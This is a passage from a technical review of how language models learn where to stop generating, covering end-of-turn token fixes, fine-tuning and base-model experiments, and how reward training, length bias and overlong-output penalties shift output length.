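The discussion *Update generation_config.json* identifies the cause and proposes adding the end-of-turn token to the file. When one participant tested the change by asking for a haiku under greedy decoding, the model wrote three lines and the marker, and the software stopped. Another had seen the original version go on to write the user's text, but after the change got an endless series of empty assistant messages, presumably because some other part of the software was still missing the marker. Several people also had to change settings in their own programs. For example, one had to stop the program from hiding special tokens and then add the marker as a stop string.

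Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide from an open-source training project, explains that the repair is small because it changes only the list of token IDs that stop generation. The corrected list for Llama 3's chat models contains three IDs, one for each kind of ending. Up to three files in a model's directory can specify an end token, and their values can differ, but the program normally uses only the file with the generation settings. Training doesn't use this list, so editing it doesn't change the model.

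The Llama 3 case is unusually informative because a model with the same weights ran on through twenty messages with one stop list and stopped after a haiku with another. The prompts were different, but Techinix's output shows directly that the model produced the correct end-of-turn marker after its first answer. Microsoft's guide to ChatML had already advised programmers to add the end-of-turn marker as a stop string.

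### What the extra text reveals

These faults can look alike on screen because many programs hide special tokens. In either case, the user sees an answer followed by unwanted text. The raw tokens show whether the model produced an end marker.

In Techinix's output, the model marked the end of its answer with a token that should have stopped generation, but generation continued. Retraining the model to stop would have been pointless, since it was already producing that token.

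A model may also omit the marker and still begin the user's next message or a new reply. In the bug report that Clay-Atlas thought matched the OpenHermes failure, a fine-tuned model produced several responses in one output. The change from one response to the next suggests that the model still registered a boundary, much as the Baidu model jumped from a finished answer to a new web page. Such a change is weaker evidence than a marker, because a person has to judge from the text where the answer ended, and a model can change the subject without finishing its answer.

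If the output keeps adding sentences to the same answer until it reaches the length limit, it doesn't show whether the model represents where the answer ends. A model without a usable end token has to produce some other token, and another sentence may be the most probable continuation even if the model's hidden states distinguish complete answers from incomplete ones. Testing for that distinction requires examining the hidden states.

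A correctly placed marker also does not show that the model judged the task to be done. The Llama 3 model had no task left after its first few messages, yet it ended "Still waiting..." as correctly as it had ended the original answer. Each of the twenty messages was complete as a piece of conversation, and a model that had learned only what complete chat messages look like could have ended them in the same places.

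## How little tuning makes a base model stop

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 conversations and got a capable assistant. They suggested that almost all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with people. If this is also true of stopping, the base model can already predict where answers end, and fine-tuning only has to teach it to produce a stop token there. Other researchers have tested the general claim by changing base models as little as possible, and in one experiment they raised the stop probability by hand.

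### The tokens that fine-tuning changes

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for the tokens that fine-tuning changes. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 requests under greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base version the same request and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and second or third at another 14.5%. At the remaining 7.8%, the chat model's tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" at the start of a reply or "However" before a warning. The facts in the answers mostly came from tokens that the base model would also have chosen.

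The stop token could easily be among the 7.8%, but these figures don't show whether it is. The chat model's replies averaged 247 words, so at most about one position in 250 was a stop, and Lin and colleagues don't report how the base model ranked the stop token there. The rank would also have been hard to interpret, because their prompt for the base model opens the answer with three backticks, a common way of setting off a block of text. A base model that predicted that the answer was over would probably write three more backticks, not EOS.

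Fine-tuning can also change where a reply ends without directly changing the stop probability. One of the tokens that often changed begins the word "Remember", which introduces a closing summary, and the chat models frequently invited the user to ask more questions. After a sentence like either of these, even a base model probably assigns a higher probability to stopping.

Lin and colleagues then changed only the prompt, not the weights. Their method, called URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three sample conversations before the request, 1,011 tokens in all. On a five-point scale, with OpenAI's models as judges, it raised the base Llama 2 model's score from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the chat model's 4.47. The length of the answers depended on the samples, averaging 87 words with plain ones and 200 with URIAL's fuller ones. One answer in the paper, from the base version of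 Mistral-7B, ends with "Is there anything else you would like to know?", the last line of one of the samples. The base model seems to have copied this ending from the prompt, as one would expect if it stops by convention.

The general claim doesn't hold for everything fine-tuning teaches. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes giving a base model only the superficial part of what its tuned counterpart had learned. That was enough for safety, but the model still did worse than the tuned model on math word problems and a test of truthfulness.

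### Training on replies without requests

A change that affects few tokens can still be complicated. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program might match a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of its moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated. The researchers therefore looked for the simplest changes that would make a base model answer requests.

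In their first method, response tuning, they took the 1,030 examples in Zhou and colleagues' collection, replaced every request with an empty string, and trained the model on the replies alone. Each reply still ended with EOS. They used AlpacaEval to compare the result with a model trained on the same examples with the requests included. In this benchmark, a language model judges two answers to the same request, and a correction offsets its preference for longer ones. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

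Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the comparisons, and the base model won 2.4%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require examples that match replies to requests. Hewitt and colleagues found that the base model already had that information. It assigned the right reply a higher probability than a reply to some other request 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did (77.4%).

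They also checked two ways the training might have revealed the connection. Replacing the labels "user" and "assistant" with meaningless letters hardly changed the win rate, which was 41.8%. About a tenth of the replies began by restating the request, but rewriting those replies made no clear difference either. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment that also left out the user's label in training, and its models could still handle requests.

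Response tuning is useful for studying stopping because the model never sees a request during fine-tuning. It can learn from this data that replies tend to end after a closing sentence or a few hundred tokens, but not that an answer to a request for seven rivers ends after the seventh. If a response-tuned model does stop there, it must have learned to connect the request with the ending in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether such models do this. A model that often stopped in badly wrong places would probably have won less than 43% of the time, but a judge comparing whole answers could easily miss an ending that was a sentence early or late.

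### Poems, sums and chess games

Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good replies. Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title or solving a school arithmetic problem. They used two base models, Llama-2-7B and an early OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives each narrowly trained model's win rate against the same base model trained on the full collection of requests and replies.

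| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,030 varied replies, no requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 arithmetic problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems explained it in ordinary prose. The model trained on chess games responded with a chess game, as it did to almost everything. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves, which makes the first tokens very predictable. Each game ended with EOS in their format, just as each poem did, so learning to produce an end marker isn't enough to turn a model into an assistant, because the model also has to begin an answer.

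Every solution in the arithmetic model's training data ends with four hash signs and the numerical answer. After training, the model also put this ending on most of its answers to ordinary questions, including questions with no numerical answer.

This ending is clearly a convention, since an explanation of state names has no reason to end with a number. But the training data had only arithmetic solutions, so the model couldn't have learned from it where an explanation of state names is complete. The model may have recognized that point from pretraining and added its new ending there. Or it may have learned only that a solution runs to a few sentences. To tell which, someone would have to check whether the hash signs came later in answers that needed more text.

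### Three rules written by hand

Hewitt and colleagues finally replaced training with three rules. They multiplied the base model's probability for each token by a probability from the rules:

p_a(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x).

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one. The rules give each token a score r, and p_rules is proportional to e^r, so each token's base probability is multiplied by e^r and then rescaled. Before rescaling, a score of 0 leaves a token's probability unchanged, +1 multiplies it by about 2.7, and −4 divides it by about 55.

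One rule gives fixed scores to 15 tokens. It lowers words such as "I", "We" and "should", which the base model often used to refuse requests for no good reason, and slightly raises line breaks, list symbols and the exclamation mark. Another rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared in the reply, which discourages repetition. The remaining rule raises the score of EOS in proportion to the length of the reply. After n tokens, the score is

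r(EOS) = 15n/250 = 0.06n.

All the experiments used greedy decoding, so a reply ends when EOS becomes the most probable token. The table shows how quickly the rule makes this easier. The last column assumes that the most likely word has a base probability of 0.5 and gets no score from the other rules.

| Length of reply so far | Factor by which the rule multiplies EOS | Base probability of EOS needed to end the reply |
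|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 50 tokens | 20 | 1 in 40 |
| 100 tokens | 403 | 1 in 800 |
| 150 tokens | 8,100 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 200 tokens | 163,000 | 1 in 330,000 |

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, about as many as the model trained on arithmetic did. It won 10.4% without the EOS rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the 15 fixed scores. So the EOS rule mattered most, although it depends only on the reply's length.

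The rules also affect one another, so the 14 points that the model lost without the EOS rule don't measure the effect of stopping alone. As a reply gets longer, the repetition penalty applies to more words and the model has to use stranger ones, which ending the reply early avoids. The fixed scores probably affect stopping too. They lower the probability of the angle bracket and vertical bar that begin each role label in Hewitt and colleagues' format. A base model that has finished an answer may well write the label for the next message, and making that label less likely leaves more probability for EOS.

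### What the length rule depends on

The result fits the idea that stopping is mostly convention. The rule depends only on position, yet adding it to the other two more than doubled the win rate. It also imposed a typical length regardless of the request. Every reply ended before 250 tokens, according to a comment in the researchers' code, so someone who asked for a long essay would have received a short one. Much of what fine-tuning teaches about stopping may be equally crude, a general tendency to make replies shorter than web pages.

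The rule multiplies the base model's probability of EOS by a factor that grows only 6% with each token, or about 3.3 times over a 20-token sentence. The base model's probability can change far more than that from one token to the next. Bai and colleagues found that adding a single line break to the end of a story made EOS about 250 times less probable for GPT-2. The base model therefore has more influence over exactly where a reply ends, although the rule determines roughly how long the reply can become.

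Suppose the base model gives EOS a probability of 1 in 100 after a complete answer, 1 in 10,000 at the end of any other sentence, and 1 in 100 million in the middle of a sentence. If the most likely word again has a probability of 0.5, the reply can end after a complete answer from token 66 on, and after any sentence from token 142 on. It couldn't end in the middle of a sentence until token 296, which no reply reached. If the base model instead gave EOS a probability of 1 in 10,000 everywhere, the same rule would end every reply at token 142, usually in the middle of a sentence.

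So a base model may already have a sense of where a text could end, which the rule makes usable. But this doesn't mean it can judge whether it has completed the task. It could stop in sensible-looking places by recognizing the ends of paragraphs and web pages, without comparing its answer with the request.

The win rate measures the quality of answers, not the accuracy of stops, so it can't show how much the base model contributes. The EOS rule may have helped Llama 2 simply by removing unwanted text after an adequate answer, the kind of text that had lowered the Baidu model's score so much. Hewitt and colleagues didn't report a comparison with replies cut off at the same length, either at any token or at the nearest full stop, which would have shown whether it mattered where the base model stopped.

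### Conversations in the pretraining data

A serious objection to all of these experiments is that a base model's pretraining data may already have contained conversations between users and assistants. If it did, the model has in effect had some fine-tuning, and it's less surprising that a small change makes it answer and stop.

Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo because its developers hadn't deliberately included any instruction data in its pretraining, whereas nobody outside Meta could be sure about Llama 2. The two models gave similar results, so deliberately included instruction data can't explain the response-tuning or single-task results, though ordinary web pages also contain many questions followed by answers. But the researchers tested the three rules only on Llama 2, so the most direct evidence about EOS lacks this control.

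The objection applies much more strongly to recent models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and used another model to judge whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every question without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered the fewest without one, and Liu and colleagues call it nearly a pure base model. It and the Llama model needed a template to answer reliably.

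Templates made the Qwen models worse. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own chat template, and zero with a template that DeepSeek had used. Qwen's developers had pretrained their mathematics models partly on question-and-answer data from chat models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers joined each question directly to its answer as ordinary text.

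If so, these models may have learned a different meaning for EOS. When a document consists of one question and its answer, the document ends where the answer ends. Training on such documents would teach a base model to stop after answering, as an assistant does, without any turn markers. However, Liu and colleagues measured only whether the models answered, so an output that answered the question and then kept going would still have counted as an answer.

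Even recent base models can be bad at stopping. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained ten base models from several families with rewards for correct answers, reports that a base model "often fails to stop appropriately" early in that training. It also warns that Qwen2.5 is a poor example of a base model because its developers used so much synthetic data. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a similar problem in reward training that scaled to a trillion parameters. When the format didn't require EOS after the answer, the model kept adding garbled text and never properly stopped. The reward training may have caused some of this, but neither size nor pretraining prevented it.

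Many developers now add conversations on purpose during mid-training, but they disagree about whether to include the turn markers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes short training runs done to test this. The developers used the same conversations in different formats and then gave the models the usual tests for base models.

| Format | GSM8K (arithmetic) | CruxEval (code) |
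|---|---|---|
| No template or special tokens | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Chat template in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Chat template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

The models trained with special tokens picked up these turn markers in a short training run. They then wrote them in test answers where the testers expected plain text, and the scoring programs couldn't read the results. As in the Baidu case, a score of zero didn't mean that the model could no longer solve the problems. The developers removed the template and the markers and separated questions from answers with line breaks. They kept the conversations because mixing them with instruction data and worked reasoning had raised the average score on the base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7.

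Other developers introduce the markers at this stage anyway. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes models whose vocabulary included chat tokens from the start, including one that closes the assistant's message. These tokens kept their random starting values until mid-training, and training the larger model became unstable when they suddenly came into use. The developers solved this by setting each token's starting values to the average of those for the ordinary tokens that spell it, and by training only the network's input and output layers for the first 100 steps.

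*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen3 base models on records in Qwen's chat template, about 180,000 of them for the 4-billion-parameter model. It computed the loss on every token, including those in system and user messages, so the model learns to predict the end-of-turn marker after every message. It would not be surprising if such a model stopped correctly after a little further tuning, but that would be almost no evidence of what models learn about stopping from ordinary text.

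## How reward training moves the stopping point

In pretraining and fine-tuning, a model learns to predict stopping points that somebody else chose. In reward training, the model writes and ends its own outputs, and a program or another model scores them. No example shows the right place to stop, so the stopping point moves toward wherever the reward is highest.

### What a score does to the stop probability

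An output's advantage is its score minus the average score for the same prompt. If the advantage is positive, training raises the probability of stopping where the output ended and lowers it at every earlier position, because continuing from there led to an above-average score. If the advantage is negative, training does the opposite at each position.

The average effect is simple. At a given position, let h be the stop probability, R_stop the average score of outputs that end there, and R_go the average score of outputs that continue. The average push on the stop token's raw score (the number that the network converts into h) is proportional to

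h × (1 − h) × (R_stop − R_go).

Reward training raises the probability of stopping when stopping leads to a higher reward than continuing. If the reward depends only on whether the task is done, an internal estimate of completion helps the model get that reward. A reward that also favours long outputs makes the model stop later, whether or not the task is done.

The factor h × (1 − h) also limits how much the model can learn from the reward. It is 0.25 when h is one half and about one millionth when h is one in a million. A model that almost never stops at a given point will therefore hardly learn to stop there, however well stopping would score.

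*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a small case in which reward training corrects where the model stops. The task is to multiply a list of 1s and −1s. Long training texts give the running product after each number and then EOS, while short ones give only the final product and then EOS. If fewer than a third of the texts are long, the trained model writes the first number and stops. The paper proves that a round of training on rewarded outputs has the same effect as next-token training with a different share of long texts.

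Suppose 10% of the texts are long at first. Short answers are guesses that are right half the time, and long answers are always right, so each round of reward training doubles the ratio of long outputs to short ones. The model's probability of stopping after the first number is 0.82 before reward training, then 0.69, 0.53 and 0.36 after successive rounds. After the third round, greedy decoding continues to the end of the calculation. The stop probability falls because short outputs are wrong more often, even though nobody labelled them as unfinished.

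### Preference training and longer answers

The reward for chat assistants originally came from preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the assistant to raise this score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The standard algorithm for this was proximal policy optimization (PPO).

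Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They used models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of preferences. They sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin, so a gain there couldn't come from length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length,

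reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a fixed target. OpenAI models judged the results against the fine-tuned model.

| | WebGPT (human ratings) | Stack (upvotes) | RLCD (generated preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
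| Win rate with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The Stack answers started close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow. The length formula does not depend on the question, yet it produced nearly the same win rates as the learned reward.

A judge's preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this. On WebGPT, answers from the model trained with the length formula averaged only 118 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48%. They suspect that the penalty for drifting prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to add description to get longer. A crude reward for length can therefore change what a model writes as well as where it stops.

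The reward models greatly exaggerated a slight preference for longer answers in the data. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with the WebGPT preferences only 55.7% of the time, but the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. Balancing the Stack data so that the preferred answer was the longer one half the time removed the correlation there. Training with the new reward model shortened the answers to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. Balancing did not remove the correlation on RLCD, where it stayed at 0.62.

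### A fixed penalty for a missing end

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. Its reward model learned to score a summary only at the EOS token. The model also outputs a number at each of the other tokens, but those numbers are meaningless and almost always negative. In one example, it outputs −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the question mark after it, and 0.65 at EOS, which is the summary's reward.

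A summary that reaches the limit of 53 tokens without EOS has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave every such summary a reward of −1, as they believe OpenAI did. This "EOS trick" keeps the reward defined and discourages summaries that run past the limit.

A reward of −1 for leaving out EOS isn't always a punishment, though. The researchers set the scale so that human summaries averaged zero, but their largest reward model gave scores of −3.4 and −4.0 to two summaries from a fine-tuned model that hadn't yet had reward training. Leaving out EOS would have earned more in both cases. The penalty encourages a model to end with EOS only when finished summaries usually score above −1. The final models still always learned to do so.

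The rule concerns the marker and the token limit, so it can teach a model to finish in time without teaching it what a complete summary contains. Other parts of the reward improved the content. The reward-trained models wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned ones, but they also won more often when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

### Length bias since 2025

Better reward models still have a length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between response length and reward, even for reward models trained to avoid this bias.

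One correction adjusts the reward model's scores after it has produced them. It estimates the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts that average from each answer's score. Suppose a 300-token answer scores 2.0 and answers of about that length average 1.6, while a 100-token answer scores 1.5 and answers of about that length average 0.9. The corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. *CoLD* (2025) lists this method alongside simpler ones, such as a penalty proportional to length, and another that changes how much length counts depending on the request.

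*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that subtracting the average assumes an answer's true quality doesn't depend on its length. That is wrong for many tasks. If most short answers in a collection are short because they left something out, the correction removes part of the penalty they deserved. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can redirect training toward another.

A correction for length bias can also pass its tests and then fail during training, because the assistant's outputs keep changing. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, reports that fixes made in advance often didn't prevent the bias. The team instead monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model when outputs grew longer without getting better.

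*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) has the clearest recent comparison. Ordinary preference training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the paper's method, which rescales rewards to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, at least as good as with ordinary training. The model evidently didn't need the extra 1,100 or so tokens to improve, so the ordinary reward seems to have taught it to write longer answers than necessary.

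### Dividing by the length of the output

Many reasoning models train on problems with checkable answers, where a program compares the final answer with the correct one. This comparison gives no extra reward for length, but length can still affect training through the way the algorithm distributes the reward over the tokens.

The most common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of G outputs. The advantage of output i is

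A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is its reward. Apart from an optional penalty for drifting, training maximizes the average over questions of

(1/G) × Σ_i (1/|o_i|) × Σ_t min[ρ_it × A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i].

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in output i. The ratio ρ_it is the current model's probability for token t divided by that token's probability when the model generated it. The clip function limits how much one update can gain by moving that ratio away from 1.

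The factor 1/|o_i| affects stopping because it spreads an output's advantage evenly over its tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and 100 tokens, each token gets −0.01. If it has 1,000 tokens, each gets −0.001, so the decision to stop at the end of the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty. When answers are right, each token of a shorter one gets a larger positive advantage. The model therefore learns to write short answers when it is right and long ones when it is wrong, even though the reward itself does not depend on length.

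Liu and colleagues described this bias and proposed a version called Dr. GRPO. It divides every output by the same constant, such as the token limit, and leaves out the standard deviation. A wrong token then gets the same penalty in an answer of any length. They found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, and they suspect it came from pretraining, where packing gives all sequences the same length and dividing by it does no harm.

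GRPO and its corrected version, Dr. GRPO, were each used to train a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Outputs grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising. After the improvement slowed, outputs kept growing with GRPO but largely stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. The two versions also differ in how they use the standard deviation, so the length term may not account for the whole difference.

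Other researchers have found a smaller effect or none worth correcting. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the pushes from correct and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in a related algorithm, GSPO. *R²PO* (2026) reports a test on 100 school arithmetic problems in which GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. Most of the gap existed before reward training, perhaps because hard problems lead to both long answers and mistakes. So a length gap between correct and wrong answers, like the one *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports for Qwen3-1.7B-Base under GRPO, doesn't by itself show that the division caused it.

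There is better evidence that wrong answers matter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that a simpler form of training produces longer outputs when it uses both right and wrong answers than when it uses right answers alone. But removing the division doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. In *VL Norm* (2025), GRPO's division averaged 68.0% and Dr. GRPO's constant averaged 66.2% across four combinations of task and model size.

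### Outputs that reach the limit

Reward training also needs a rule for outputs that the length limit cuts off. These outputs usually have no final answer, so by default they count as wrong. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected in *DAPO* that this can punish sound reasoning merely for being unfinished. They first tried excluding cut-off outputs from the loss, so that the model learned nothing from them.

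The second method adds a graded penalty to the reward, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The penalty depends on the output's length n, the length limit L and the width C of a zone just below that limit.

| Length of output | Penalty | With L = 20,480 and C = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| n ≤ L − C | 0 | 0 up to 16,384 tokens |
| L − C < n ≤ L | ((L − C) − n) / C | −0.5 at 18,432 tokens |
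| n > L | −1 | −1 |

A right answer that ends exactly at the limit gets 1 − 1 = 0, still more than the −1 for a wrong answer of ordinary length. Inside the penalty zone, another 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by about 0.24. Turning a wrong answer into a right one adds 2, so those tokens raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of being right by more than 12 percentage points. Before the zone, extra tokens carry no penalty. A model that could estimate its chance of success would score higher under this rule, but a model could also avoid the penalty by learning to finish by about 16,000 tokens.

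Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, adding one change at a time, and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. GRPO alone scored 30%. The filter raised this to 36%, looser clipping to 38%, the graded penalty to 41%, and equal weight for every token to 42%. Leaving out questions that the model answered correctly every time or never brought the score to 50%. The filter and the graded penalty, the two rules about length, account for nine of the twenty points gained, although the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added. The scores also don't show whether the model became better at choosing where to stop or only received a less noisy reward.

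Later results on the filter conflict, partly because the length limits differed. In the training of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the filter helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. With a limit of about 32,000, the model trained without the filter was more accurate and more concise. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, also found a large benefit at 8,000 tokens and little at 20,000. Many outputs cut off at the lower limit contained useful reasoning that was still in progress, while those that reached the higher limit were more often repetitive.

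When an output is stuck in a loop, the filter removes the only signal that would discourage the loop. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that filtering brought no benefit and that more outputs reached the limit, and it suggests repetition as a possible reason. *VL Norm* reports that with a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle, the filter gave the longest outputs and the graded penalty gave the shortest, and neither was effective.

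But *Part I* has evidence pointing the other way. As instruction-tuned models trained longer, more of their overlong outputs repeated themselves and couldn't end. With the filter, this share fell and stayed low. *Part I* takes this as a sign that punishing cut-off outputs had damaged the model's ability to predict EOS. That is possible, but the study measured repetition, not the stop probability.

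Penalizing cut-off outputs is a weak way to teach a looping model to stop. These outputs contain no stop token, and a negative advantage lowers the probability of the tokens the model did write. That probability shifts to the alternatives in proportion to how probable they already are, so if the stop token has a one-in-a-million chance inside the loop, it gains almost nothing. The model can learn to avoid entering the loop but learns very little about how to end one.

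Average length is a poor measure of how reward training changes when a model stops. Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of outputs that hit the length limit separately from the length of those that ended on their own. In some unstable runs, the models repeated themselves until they hit the limit, which raised the average without any deeper reasoning.

Developers still use the graded penalty. *ReSPO* (2026) describes a training run in which the penalty is zero up to 4,096 tokens and rises to a full point at 8,192. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts the penalty to agents, models that work through a task over many turns, by replacing the single token limit with a range of budgets.

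### Telling a length habit from a useful delay

Longer outputs could mean that a model has learned to continue until it succeeds, or that it has learned to write more in general. Problems the model already solves every time help distinguish these explanations, because more work can't make those answers more accurate.

When all the outputs for a question are correct, their GRPO advantages are zero, so the question has no effect on training. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that outputs for such questions still grew longer, both on training problems and on new ones. The model must have carried the change over from other problems. Words such as "however" and "wait", which often open another round of checking, also became more common on both easy and hard problems.

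This is good evidence of a general length habit, but the habit wasn't the whole change. The growth was larger on hard problems, where extra checking can turn a wrong answer into a right one. (Fine-tuning on examples also lengthened the answers to the easy questions, so a habit of this kind doesn't require a reward.)

Changing the reward can change output length even when the task stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three rewards for a model on the same task, answering questions about sound. When the reward depended only on the final answer, outputs shrank almost to nothing. When it also scored the reasoning steps but had no length penalty, outputs grew without limit. Adding the penalty kept the length steady.

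A reward can also depend on whether longer reasoning helps with a particular question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) proposes estimating this from the model's existing outputs for each question. The reward favours longer reasoning where it improves accuracy, penalizes it where short answers do as well, and is otherwise neutral. This encourages a model to estimate how much work a question needs, but the model could do so from the question's wording, without ever checking whether its solution is complete.

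A more direct test of these possibilities would compare the stop probability on identical text before and after reward training. The text would include complete correct solutions, wrong solutions, and correct solutions cut off before the last step. If the model had learned a general habit of writing longer responses, the stop probability should fall after all three. If it had learned to stop when it had solved the problem, the stop probability should stay high after the complete correct solutions and fall after the others.

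## What stop probabilities and hidden states track in tuned models

Anyone with a model's weights can compute its stop probability at every position in a text, whereas an output shows only where decoding ended. Researchers can hold the text fixed, change one thing about the input or the training, and see whether the stop probability changes.

In their work on empty outputs, Yoshida and colleagues measured the probability that a model stops at the first position, which produces an empty reply. The geometric mean was about 1 in 9,000 for the base model LLaMA-7B. It was lower for two versions fine-tuned on full responses, at about 1 in 56,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco. These averages stayed roughly the same whether the reference reply was short or long, so the stop probability at this position carried little information about how much there was to write.

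### Where a medical report ends

In *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted models that describe the findings in a chest X-ray, mainly LLaVA-Med, which reads images and text and builds on Mistral-7B. They froze the model's weights and added small networks that adjust its hidden states as it writes, training these networks on 1,000 reports. One version gave disease words extra weight in the loss. Later versions also included the end marker in the loss, first at the normal weight and then at five times that weight.

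Extra weight on disease words improved the content. On CheXpert Plus, one of the two datasets, the score for naming the right conditions rose from 23.3 to 33.5. But the model still assigned little probability to stopping where the radiologist's report ended. Training on the end marker produced a peak in stop probability there, and the heavier weight made the peak higher.

The table compares the length of each generated report with the radiologist's. "Short" and "long" mean a difference of more than five words.

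| Training | CheXpert Plus: short | CheXpert Plus: long | MIMIC-CXR: short | MIMIC-CXR: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease words only | 54.0% | 19.4% | 9.1% | 81.6% |
| End marker added, normal weight | 49.5% | 23.0% | 9.1% | 82.9% |
| End marker at five times the weight | 30.5% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 31.8% |

At the normal weight, the peak had little effect on where reports ended. One possible reason is that the peak, though clearly visible, was too low for the decoder to choose EOS. Another is that Wu and colleagues measured the peak on the radiologists' text, and the model's own reports may not reach a similar point.

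The heavier weight had a large effect, and the loss partly explains it. If a fraction q of similar-looking places are ends and each end counts w times, the best stop probability is no longer q but

h = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w = 5, a place where one report in five ends gets a stop probability of 0.56 instead of 0.2. Weighting therefore makes the model stop earlier by raising its stop probability above the rate at which reports actually end. The real shift was probably smaller, because the training also included a second loss that kept the adapted model close to a copy with sample reports in its prompt. Earlier stopping is consistent with the results on MIMIC-CXR, where the average report shrank from 75 to 46 words and most of the errors changed from running on to stopping short, but on CheXpert Plus the average report grew from 34 to 45 words. The formula doesn't explain that growth, though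 differences between training runs may account for some of it.

In both datasets, the heavier weight brought the average length close to the radiologists' average, which was about 45 words for CheXpert Plus and 51 for MIMIC-CXR. Individual reports matched less well. On CheXpert Plus, the typical error was 19 words, about the same as at the normal weight. So the model seems to have learned how long reports usually are, but not how long each one should be. Some of the error is unavoidable, because a radiologist can choose how many normal findings to list.

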